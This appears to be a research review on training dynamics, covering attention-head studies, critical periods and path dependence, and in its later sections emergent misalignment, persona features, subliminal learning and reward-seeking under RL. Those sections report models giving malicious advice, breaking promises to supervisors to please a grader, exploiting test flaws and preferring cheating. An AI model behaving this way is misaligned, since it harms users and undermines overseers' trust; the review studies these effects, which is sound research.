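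A component may also change its role before training ends. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia language models unfinished sentences about two people, one of them named twice. In one, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, so the next name should be "Mary". At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights scored the right name above the repeated one in only 32% of such sentences, although its loss on ordinary text was falling steadily. Some attention heads were copying the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the middle layers' activity at the second "John" with random numbers, the average score of the right name relative to the wrong one rose from −0.75 to +0.17. In the finished model, the same replacement lowered it from 3.79 to −0.34. Studying only the finished model would therefore reveal little about what drove its earlier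 behaviour. These experiments used saved copies of the model without training them further, so they don't show whether the copying heads affected what the model learned next.

Researchers can answer that question with a training-time intervention, which changes the component while the network is still learning, so the rest of the network can adapt.

### Attention heads that track syntax

Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied polygons in toy models) ran such an experiment on BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to specialise in grammatical relations. When "nests" is hidden in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head might attend to the verb "builds" and another to the adjective "ugly". The researchers measured this syntactic attention by checking how often the best head for each relation attended most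 to the grammatically right word.

Syntactic attention rose abruptly during a steep fall in the loss, between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammatical ability, as measured by the BLiMP test, improved soon afterwards. BLiMP consists of pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself", and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

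To find out whether the heads were responsible for the ability, the researchers added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the strongest attention between them in any head. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained models with three random seeds in each setting.

| Syntactic attention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 300,000 steps |
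|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the heads throughout training reduced grammar accuracy, as expected if the ability depends on them. The gap at 100,000 steps is about twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence for three seeds but not conclusive. The suppressed models still stayed well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they had evidently found other ways to handle some of the grammar.

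Promoting syntactic attention made the loss much worse and didn't significantly improve grammar. Chen and colleagues suggest that grammatical ability only requires this attention to pass some threshold, because in the promoted models the ability appeared while the attention was still rising.

Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, and made the later jump in syntactic attention earlier and larger. The researchers think this is because syntactic attention competes with another strategy. In models with permanent suppression, the loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before it does in ordinary training. At the same time, these models got better at using long stretches of context, so they may have been relying on the general subject of a passage instead of its grammar. Brief suppression might let a model benefit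 somewhat from this strategy before it learns syntax. However, the improvement in loss from brief suppression had disappeared by 300,000 steps.

If the penalty suppressing syntactic attention continued well after the alternative strategy had appeared, the usual jump in syntactic attention was smaller, and with a long enough penalty it didn't happen at all. The models were worst when the penalty ended while the alternative strategy was just taking hold.

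### How far the BERT experiment can be trusted

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the added term could have affected some factor entangled with syntactic attention, and that this factor could have caused the loss of grammatical ability. Their main reply is that when they moved the jump in syntactic attention earlier or later, the improvement in grammar still came after it. This makes an unrelated side effect less likely, but something closely tied to syntactic attention would follow the same timing. A control that penalised an equal amount of attention between grammatically unrelated words would have helped.

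The researchers also looked at 25 existing BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, and found no correlation between syntactic attention and either loss or grammar accuracy. This seems to contradict the experiment, but the threshold could explain both results. If all 25 models have enough syntactic attention to be above it, the remaining differences may not matter. The threshold is still a guess, and testing several intermediate strengths of suppression would show whether it exists.

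### Clamping parts of the induction circuit

Singh and colleagues intervened more precisely by clamping, or forcing part of a network's internal activity to chosen values at every training step while the rest learns normally. Each sequence in their task showed two handwritten characters with labels, followed by one of the characters again for the network to label. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them did not help. The network guessed between the two labels it had just seen for a long time, until its accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

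They suspected that the delay came from several parts that are useful only together. The simplest version is a network that computes the product abc of three weights, with a target of 1 and every weight starting at 0.1. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

and likewise for b and c. While the other two weights are small, each one barely moves. The product is still below 0.01 at time 5 but reaches 0.5 at time 9.1. If we clamp c at 1, the product reaches 0.5 at time 2.3. If we clamp both b and c at 1, a learns at its full speed from the start, with no plateau, and the product reaches 0.5 at time 0.6.

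The researchers looked for such parts in the real network by supplying some of the induction circuit's operations and watching the network learn the rest.

| Operations supplied from the start | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer does | A plateau, then a change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
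| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Almost smoothly |
| The first layer and matching | Smoothly |

They concluded that three parts depend on each other: the first layer copies information from the previous token, the second layer matches the character to its earlier appearance, and the network copies the label to the output. Researchers had tended to assume that copying the label was easy.

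This division also explained how the data affect the delay. Using more characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while using more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the formation of the whole circuit.

These experiments are strong evidence that one learned part can speed up the learning of another, at least in tiny networks. But the clamps supplied perfect versions of each part, whereas in normal training all the parts are half-formed at once, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

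### Strategies that compete and help each other

In a related task, where each character keeps the same label throughout training, transformers can learn to use the context and later stop using it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigated why a network would learn a strategy it later abandons. The experiments used two-layer transformers and 12,800 kinds of character, with 20 images of each.

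The network first used in-context learning, finding the character in the context that matches the new one and copying its label. It gradually switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it remembers the character's label from training and picks out that label from the context, whichever character it is attached to. Swapping the two labels in the context showed which strategy the network was using, because in-context learning then produces the swapped label and the hybrid strategy produces the one from training.

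The two strategies used the same second layer, which copies a label from the context to the output. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into saved copies of the network from earlier in the run, the copies behaved almost as before, except those from the initial plateau. The first layer changed between the strategies. Its heads attended to the previous token during in-context learning and to the current token later.

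This sharing helps in-context learning to form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, new networks plateaued for a long time. They learned quickly if the researchers gave them a fixed second layer from a network that had ended with the hybrid strategy. That network had used in-context learning earlier, so its second layer might have kept something from that time. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer still helped, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before that it presumably hadn't formed, and afterwards it was probably too specialised.

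The hybrid strategy can also prevent in-context learning. The researchers switched the network trained only on the hybrid strategy to data that allowed both strategies. In-context learning appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they switched late. The networks received the same kind of data after the switch, so the difference came from what they had already learned. This is probably because a fully learned hybrid strategy leaves hardly any error, and so hardly any gradient for learning another strategy.

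The researchers captured both effects in a small model with four vectors:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Here abc is in-context learning, dbc is the hybrid strategy, and the starred vectors are the correct values. Products such as abc combine every entry of one vector with every entry of the others. The strategies share b and c, so progress on one helps the other. The last term makes them compete by penalising a network that has both a and d. When μ is positive, in-context learning alone can never bring the loss to zero. The network learns it faster because a has fewer entries than d, but the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it.

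If μ is zero, the faster strategy should win permanently. To bring μ close to zero, the researchers made in-context learning more accurate by using the identical image in the context instead of another image of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer ones. Correctly predicting the result of a new intervention is better evidence for the model than reproducing curves the researchers had already seen.

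### Critical learning periods

A kitten with one eye covered during its first months may never see normally with that eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They blurred the CIFAR-10 training images at the start of training by shrinking them to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then trained on sharp images for another 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times the normal level. Forty epochs of blur did the most damage when they began around epoch 30, and hardly any when they began late.

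The harm depended on the kind of disruption. Networks recovered fully from early training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the objects. A plausible explanation is that blurred images train the early layers to ignore fine detail, whereas noise teaches them nothing. In networks trained for long on blurred images, the output depended most on the weights of the top layer. Removing the blur early shifted this dependence to the middle layers, as in normal training, but removing it late did not.

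The effect was larger in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks without nonlinear operations and traced them to depth and the structure of the data. In these networks, pathways for different inputs compete to fit the same targets, as in the race between shared and separate pathways.

But the damage isn't necessarily permanent. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the blurring experiment, then found that resetting the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended nearly closed the gap. In the original schedule the learning rate shrank by 3% per epoch, so after 60 epochs of blur it was down to 16% of its initial value, and the network had to relearn with small steps. The shrinking learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Achille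 and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant one. But "critical" may be too strong a word for damage that larger steps can mostly undo. Similarly, Chen and colleagues say a critical period ends when BERT loses the chance to learn syntactic attention, but they report in an appendix that the effect of suppressing it early doesn't last in longer training.

Early learning can also leave a useful trace that ordinary tests don't detect. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled children who are adopted abroad and forget their first language by training speech recognition models on German and then switching to French. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, the models' accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, against 25.4% for a model given scrambled audio. Their final accuracy on French was about the same as that of models trained only on French (93.6% against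 93.7%). But when trained on German again, they reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only models. They also did better than models that had started with English, so the advantage didn't come just from having learned another language before French.

To locate the trace, the researchers exchanged groups of layers between models with and without early training on German. Exchanging the earliest layers shrank the advantage the most. The learning rate stayed constant after its initial warm-up, so a falling learning rate can't have preserved the trace. This is one of the better demonstrations that structure left over from earlier training affects later learning, because the models performed almost identically on French.

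Early training on artificial data can improve a language model in some ways and not others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights on strings of interleaved brackets before ordinary text. Average scores on later tasks rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three seeds. Grammar scores rose in some seeds and fell in others, although one might have expected the brackets to improve them.

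### Weight structure that doesn't show in behaviour

The lopsided and even two-weight networks compute the same function but respond differently to the next training step. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, worked out the equivalent for recurrent networks and asked whether such hidden differences can store a network's history.

In the simplest case, four lists of weights describe the whole network: m carries the input in, u and v connect the neurons to each other, and z reads the output. If the network is linear, its behaviour depends only on the four overlaps z·m, z·u, v·m and v·u, where an overlap is the sum of the products of matching entries. Six other numbers, the overlaps m·u and z·v and the squared lengths of the four lists, don't affect behaviour but do affect learning. For example, the rate at which z·m changes depends on |m|² + |z|²,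 which plays the same part as a² + b² in the two-weight network. Together, the ten numbers are enough to predict the whole course of learning under gradient flow.

Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four visible numbers and different invisible ones. The networks had identical activity and outputs, even when the researchers added noise to the inputs. When both trained on the same task, one got stuck on a plateau and the other didn't.

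In a linear network under gradient flow, the invisible numbers can't store history. For example, if the two-weight network starts with weights (a, b) = (2, 0.005), training it to a target of 1 moves them to (2.06, 0.49). Changing the target to 2 moves them to (2.20, 0.91), and changing it back to 1 returns them to exactly (2.06, 0.49). This happens because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so the product ab determines both weights, whatever the earlier targets were. The recurrent network has a larger set of conserved quantities with the same effect. In simulations, it was trained on one task, then another, then the first again, and it returned to the weights it had after the first round.

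Anything that breaks the conservation laws can let a network's earlier learning affect its later learning. Adding noise to the targets made the invisible numbers drift while behaviour stayed the same. Adam also broke the conservation laws, as does a nonlinearity. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical nonlinear networks, training one of each pair to remember the last pulse it received and the other to add up its input over time. They then trained both on the same third task until their outputs matched. A simple classifier could identify from the invisible numbers which task a network had learned first. With a little noise added to the measurements, the visible numbers no longer indicated which task came first.

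Together, these results mean that a network's past can affect its future learning through weights that have no effect on its present behaviour. But they come from separate experiments, and none trained the twin networks on a fourth task, which would have tested directly whether their stored histories changed how they learned. The theory also assumes very simple connections, and its nonlinear version requires the weights to keep a bell-shaped distribution.

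Larger networks may also be able to store hidden information. In *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026) repeatedly pushed a trained network's weights back and forth by a chosen amount. They could later recover that amount from how the weights responded to new pushes, and the network performed as well as before on new data. However, they wrote this memory deliberately, and there is no evidence yet that it changes what a network learns.

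*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists places outside the weights where a training run's history can persist, such as Adam's running averages of past gradients. An experimenter who copies a run to change one circuit therefore has to copy these averages too, or the two runs will differ in more than that circuit.

### How path dependent is training?

Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the route training took. If it is high, early circuits and early interventions can have lasting effects, and a network examined halfway through training is a good guide to the finished one. If it is low, different routes lead to much the same result. The degree of path dependence can differ from one property of a network to another.

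The general course of training seems to depend little on the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) examined 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Apart from a few outliers, performance, linguistic representations and training phases developed very consistently across the runs. Dahiya and Blondin found the same early preference for the repeated name in all nine extra runs they checked. Syntactic attention also appeared at about the same time in every ordinary BERT run.

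Scores on particular tests can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found large differences in benchmark accuracy between random seeds, even when the data came in the same order, though perplexity on Wikipedia was fairly stable. The BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues trained likewise agreed on familiar sentences but differed widely on unfamiliar ones. This isn't surprising, since the training loss does little to constrain how a network handles inputs unlike its training data.

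Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds first became more alike, then sharply diverged, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed most reliably on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of".

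Comparisons between seeds are only indirect evidence of path dependence, because different starting weights may produce different final networks regardless of what the networks learn along the way. Changing the order of the data while keeping the starting weights fixed is more informative. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) did this with modular addition and reported that certain fixed orders led to 99.5% test accuracy from only 0.3% of the possible examples. The waves that the network used to represent numbers matched the pattern in the order. The result is striking, but it comes from one researcher and one artificial task, with orders chosen to have a strong pattern. Ordinary shuffling would have a much weaker effect.

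*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on two tasks in opposite orders, then trained both on the same final data. Their behaviour became similar, but their internal representations remained different throughout the experiment. Chen and colleagues saw nearly the reverse in BERT. When they suppressed syntactic attention early in training, the model's representations ended up about as similar to an ordinary model's as those of two ordinary models with different seeds are to each other, but its output probabilities differed more than theirs did. Both studies measured representations with centred kernel alignment, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement. The studies used different tasks and changed early training in different ways, and repeating both interventions on one architecture would show which of these differences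 matters.

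## How do a model's existing concepts shape what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach it?

By the end of pretraining, a language model represents many of the characters and attitudes that appear in its training text. Fine-tuning can then change the model's behaviour either by building something new or by making more use of an existing concept. Using an existing concept often takes a smaller change to the weights, and it can also produce behaviour that was not in the fine-tuning data.

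### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the original experiments found it in roughly 20% of answers from GPT-4o, about 50% from the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

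*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original work. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes produced the broad effect. In the educational control, the model still learned to write insecure code, so the broad effect must depend on the context in which the code appears, and perhaps on what the code implies about whoever would write it.

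The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. When they mixed good and bad training data, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. They also cite Turner and colleagues, who got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers remained coherent.

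These misalignment rates are hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that changing the judge or its threshold substantially shifts the rate, even when the answers are identical. The usual score also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparisons within a study, using the same judge and a matched control, are much safer.

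### Why the broad solution is easier to reach

Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice often makes it give harmful advice on other subjects too, even though a change limited to medical advice would fit the training data. This may be because the model already has a strong feature for harmful advice in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this general feature has an activity of 3 on the training examples, and a feature for harmful medical advice has an activity of 0.5. The output is a weighted sum of the two, with both weights starting at zero. Raising the output by 1 would take a weight of 1/3 on the general feature alone or 2 on the medical feature alone. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its feature's activity, so when the output has risen by 1, the weights are about 0.32 and 0.05, and the general feature supplies 97% of the change. Questions on other subjects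 that activate the general feature will then get harmful answers too.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared a broad solution, in which the model misbehaves on many subjects, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on medical questions. They had to train the narrow model with a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change, and random changes to the weights damaged it less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary text, so it was presumably more useful during pretraining. When they removed the penalty, the narrow model drifted towards the broad solution. This test is the most informative because the model had already learned the narrow behaviour by then.

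The penalty might still have produced an unusually awkward narrow solution when better ones existed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. So the starting representations contain information about how the training will generalise, although prediction alone doesn't show that they cause that generalisation.

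The broad solution isn't always easier to learn than the narrow one. Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank correction to them. The LoRA model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, and the fully fine-tuned model 0.3%. Drake and Eberstadt argue that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding directly, so an existing concept offers little advantage. But the two methods used different learning rates. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice also did cause broad misalignment, in around 20% of answers.

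### A persona the model already has

The leading candidate for the existing concept is a persona, meaning a character with consistent traits. Wang and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They found the features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then tested each one by adding its direction to the model's internal activity. A "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

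The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before tests found any misaligned answers. Other top features involved sarcasm, and different bad datasets activated different combinations of features, so there may be no single "evil" concept behind every case. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that a feature associated with the helpful assistant lost the most activity in misaligned models, and that adding it back brought their misalignment score below 1%.

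Several results suggest that these personas come from pretraining:

- Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a single number, so it carries much less information about a character than thousands of written answers do.
- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for likely sources, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62%.
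- Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, against about 1.1% for random directions.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) likewise describes similar directions in separately fine-tuned models. But steering a finished model or ablating part of it gives only weak evidence about what drove its learning.

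Some researchers doubt that there is a stable internal change to explain. Wang and colleagues had restored a misaligned model almost completely with 35 training steps on secure code or good health advice, which fits the idea of a persona switching on and off. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly rapid recovery, but traced it largely to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. The paper found only limited evidence for consistent internal signs of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that persona explanations rely on subjective definitions, and asks whether the generalisation is surprising given the similarities in the original model's representations.

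### Changing the concept during training

Intervening on a concept during training is more informative. Many such interventions use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A researcher has the model answer questions while instructed to show a trait, such as being evil, and while instructed to show its opposite. The persona vector is the model's average internal activity in the first case minus the average in the second.

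Adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning can stop the model from becoming evil. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector supplies the shift that would fit the data, so the weights don't have to. For example, suppose fitting the training data requires a level of 1 along the persona direction, the weights supply w, and the researcher adds s. With the loss ½(w + s − 1)², training ends at w = 1 − s, which is the level that remains once the researcher stops adding the vector.

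| During training | Level supplied by the weights afterwards |
|---|---|
| No steering | 1 |
| Steering towards the persona, s = 1 | 0 |
| Steering away from it, s = −1 | 2 |
| Removing everything along the direction | 0 |

In the last case, changing w doesn't affect the output, so w gets no gradient and the model has to fit the data some other way. Concept ablation fine-tuning works similarly. In an experiment described by Drake and Eberstadt, Casademunt and colleagues removed several directions from the model's activity during training on insecure code and restored them for testing. Misalignment fell roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a Mistral model with 24 billion weights.

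Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the model with 32 billion weights and from 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. Steering with matched random directions didn't raise the rate, and the result held over three seeds at each size. They conclude that with openly harmful data the persona is part of a solution spread across the network, so removing it doesn't help. Another possibility, as in the one-number example, is that the weights compensated for the steering. This would also explain why steering towards the direction during training failed to produce broad misalignment.

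These interventions change what the model learns from the same data, and the control with random directions makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. But they may change more than the persona, because a direction that separates evil answers from kind ones may also carry tone, style or confidence. Drake and Eberstadt used Chen and colleagues' method to build a persona vector that also caused broad misalignment, but it overlapped only modestly with the direction they had found from misaligned answers.

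### Changing only the training prompt

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts rather than intervening on the model's internals. Each prompt gets an extra line asking for the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Researchers then test the model without that line. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%. The share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%, so the model hadn't simply failed to learn.

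This is probably because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code when the prompt asks for it, so the persona no longer lowers the loss by much and the gradient hardly strengthens it. The educational control in the original experiment probably worked for the same reason. Since the answers stay the same, these experiments show that producing insecure code is not enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

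The inoculation results don't show that the persona has gone. The model could learn to be malicious whenever a prompt asks for something bad, and tests without the inoculation line would miss this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that inoculation helps only partially and can still lead to undesirable generalisation. A prompt also changes the gradient in many ways at once, so it gives less specific evidence about the persona than an intervention on a direction.

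### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can pass between models through data with no apparent connection to it, whereas in emergent misalignment the data contain something bad. They instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

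The explanation is that a step towards the teacher's outputs is also, on average, a step towards the teacher's weights. Let teacher and student start from the same weights, and let the teacher move by a small amount Δ_T as it learns the trait. On any input x, the teacher's output changes by ∇f(x) · Δ_T. A student that learns to copy this output with squared error takes the step

Δ_S = η (∇f(x) · Δ_T) ∇f(x)

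Multiplying this by the teacher's movement gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = η (∇f(x) · Δ_T)²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If the teacher took a single gradient step to lower some loss, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student network each have three weights, which start at a = b = c = 1. Each network's main output is ab and its side output is ac. Training the teacher's main output towards 2 for one step of size 0.1 raises its a and b to 1.1, so its side output becomes 1.1. If the student is then trained to match only the teacher's side output, its a and c rise to 1.049. Its main output also rises to 1.049, because both outputs use a. If the student starts with b = −1 instead, the same training moves its main output from −1 to −1.049, further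 from the teacher's target of 2.

The experiments with different starting weights were consistent with this account. Number sequences from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass the trait to Qwen2.5. Among differently named models, the trait clearly transferred only between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share starting weights. The researchers also trained small student image networks to copy three extra outputs of a teacher that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The inputs were random noise and the extra outputs were unrelated to digits, but students with the teacher's starting weights learned to recognise over half of the digits in a test set. Students with other starting weights didn't learn to recognise them.

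This is strong evidence that what a model learns from a dataset depends on the model's weights. The theorem covers only a small step from identical weights and doesn't give the size of the effect. Fine-tuning a language model takes many steps and uses sampled text instead of exact outputs, so experiments are needed to measure the size of the transfer.

### Why frequent behaviours gain first

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model a behaviour it almost never shows. Reinforcement learning (RL) depends mostly on what the model already does, because it can reward only outputs the model produces.

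Suppose a model chooses among several behaviours, and behaviour i has an adjustable score θᵢ. Softmax then gives it the probability

pᵢ = e^θᵢ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂ + …)

If behaviour i earns the reward rᵢ, the average reward is r̄ = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …. Following the gradient of r̄ uphill gives

dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

The term in brackets is the behaviour's advantage, or how much better it does than average. Because of the factor pᵢ, the model learns a rare behaviour slowly, however good that behaviour is.

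Take two behaviours with rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and let p be the share of the better one. Its advantage is 0.2(1 − p) and that of the other is −0.2p, so the difference between their scores grows at 0.4p(1 − p). The softmax multiplies this by another p(1 − p), which gives

dp/dt = 0.4p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from the starting share up to one half gives the time the better behaviour needs to catch up. It takes about 33 time units from a starting share of 10%, about 270 from 1%, and about 2,530 from 0.1%. For small starting shares, the time is roughly inversely proportional to the share. If training stops at 100 time units, a model that began at 1% will still mostly show the worse behaviour.

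The research group Geodesic used this model to study behaviours that earn the same reward. If two behaviours have the same advantage A, the gap between their scores grows at A(p₁ − p₂), so the more common one increases its lead. For instance, suppose a model fails 90% of the time, succeeds in one way 6% of the time and succeeds in another way 4% of the time, with equal rewards for success. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the first way accounts for about 91.5% of outputs and the second for about 7.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to about 12. The same mathematics applies to two motives that lead to the same actions in training but to different ones elsewhere.

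Geodesic also modelled a choice between solving tasks honestly, which works 80% of the time, and cheating, which always works. As long as nearly every attempt fails, the average reward is close to zero, so the model's score for honesty grows faster than its score for cheating if honest attempts are more than 1.25 times as common. With exact gradients, cheating still wins in the end because it earns more reward. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs, so early luck matters. A behaviour with a 1% share has a 92% chance of not appearing in a batch of eight. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from identical starts settled on different behaviours depending on what they sampled first.

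In a language model, behaviours also share weights, so rewarding one can change the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an update that, leaving out noise and a correction factor, has the form

Δpᵢ ≈ η pᵢ (K_i1 p₁A₁ + K_i2 p₂A₂ + …)

Here K is a tangent kernel for the log-probabilities and A is the advantage of each output. An output gains probability if it is already likely and shares weights with other likely outputs that have high advantage. This may be how rewarding o3-mini for bad advice strengthened a persona that the grader did not need to reward directly.

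### Does reinforcement learning teach models to seek reward?

In RL, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it predicts the grader will reward, which may differ from what its developers want. In training, it is hard to distinguish from a model that bases its behaviour on what the developers want, because both produce the intended behaviour whenever the grader rewards it.

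Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the effects of the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI leadership's preferences by changing a model's beliefs about both. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model that reads about the grader in its prompt may suspect a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

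They applied this to two checkpoints from an RL run that trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, but this could be because later checkpoints absorb the documents better or are better at acting on any belief. To test this, the researchers ran 14 coding evaluations in which the documents assigned programming style preferences to different parties. As RL went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, but the gap hardly changed when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. This makes a general improvement in following beliefs a less likely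 explanation, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations and all the checkpoints came from one run.

Learning to cheat had a similar effect. The researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. So training strengthened a response to the grader that the original model already had.

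A December replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), didn't find this effect of RL in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers. Olmo and o3 differ in their data, their size and the amount of RL they received, so the two results together show only that RL alone isn't sufficient to produce the effect.

### Why varied training might favour general strategies

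A habit that helps with one kind of task is reinforced only on that task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on many. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this difference, in which a network in each training environment either reasons about reward or uses a method specific to that environment. Which approach prevails depends on how much better one is at the start, how quickly each improves with practice, and how far practice in one environment carries over to others.

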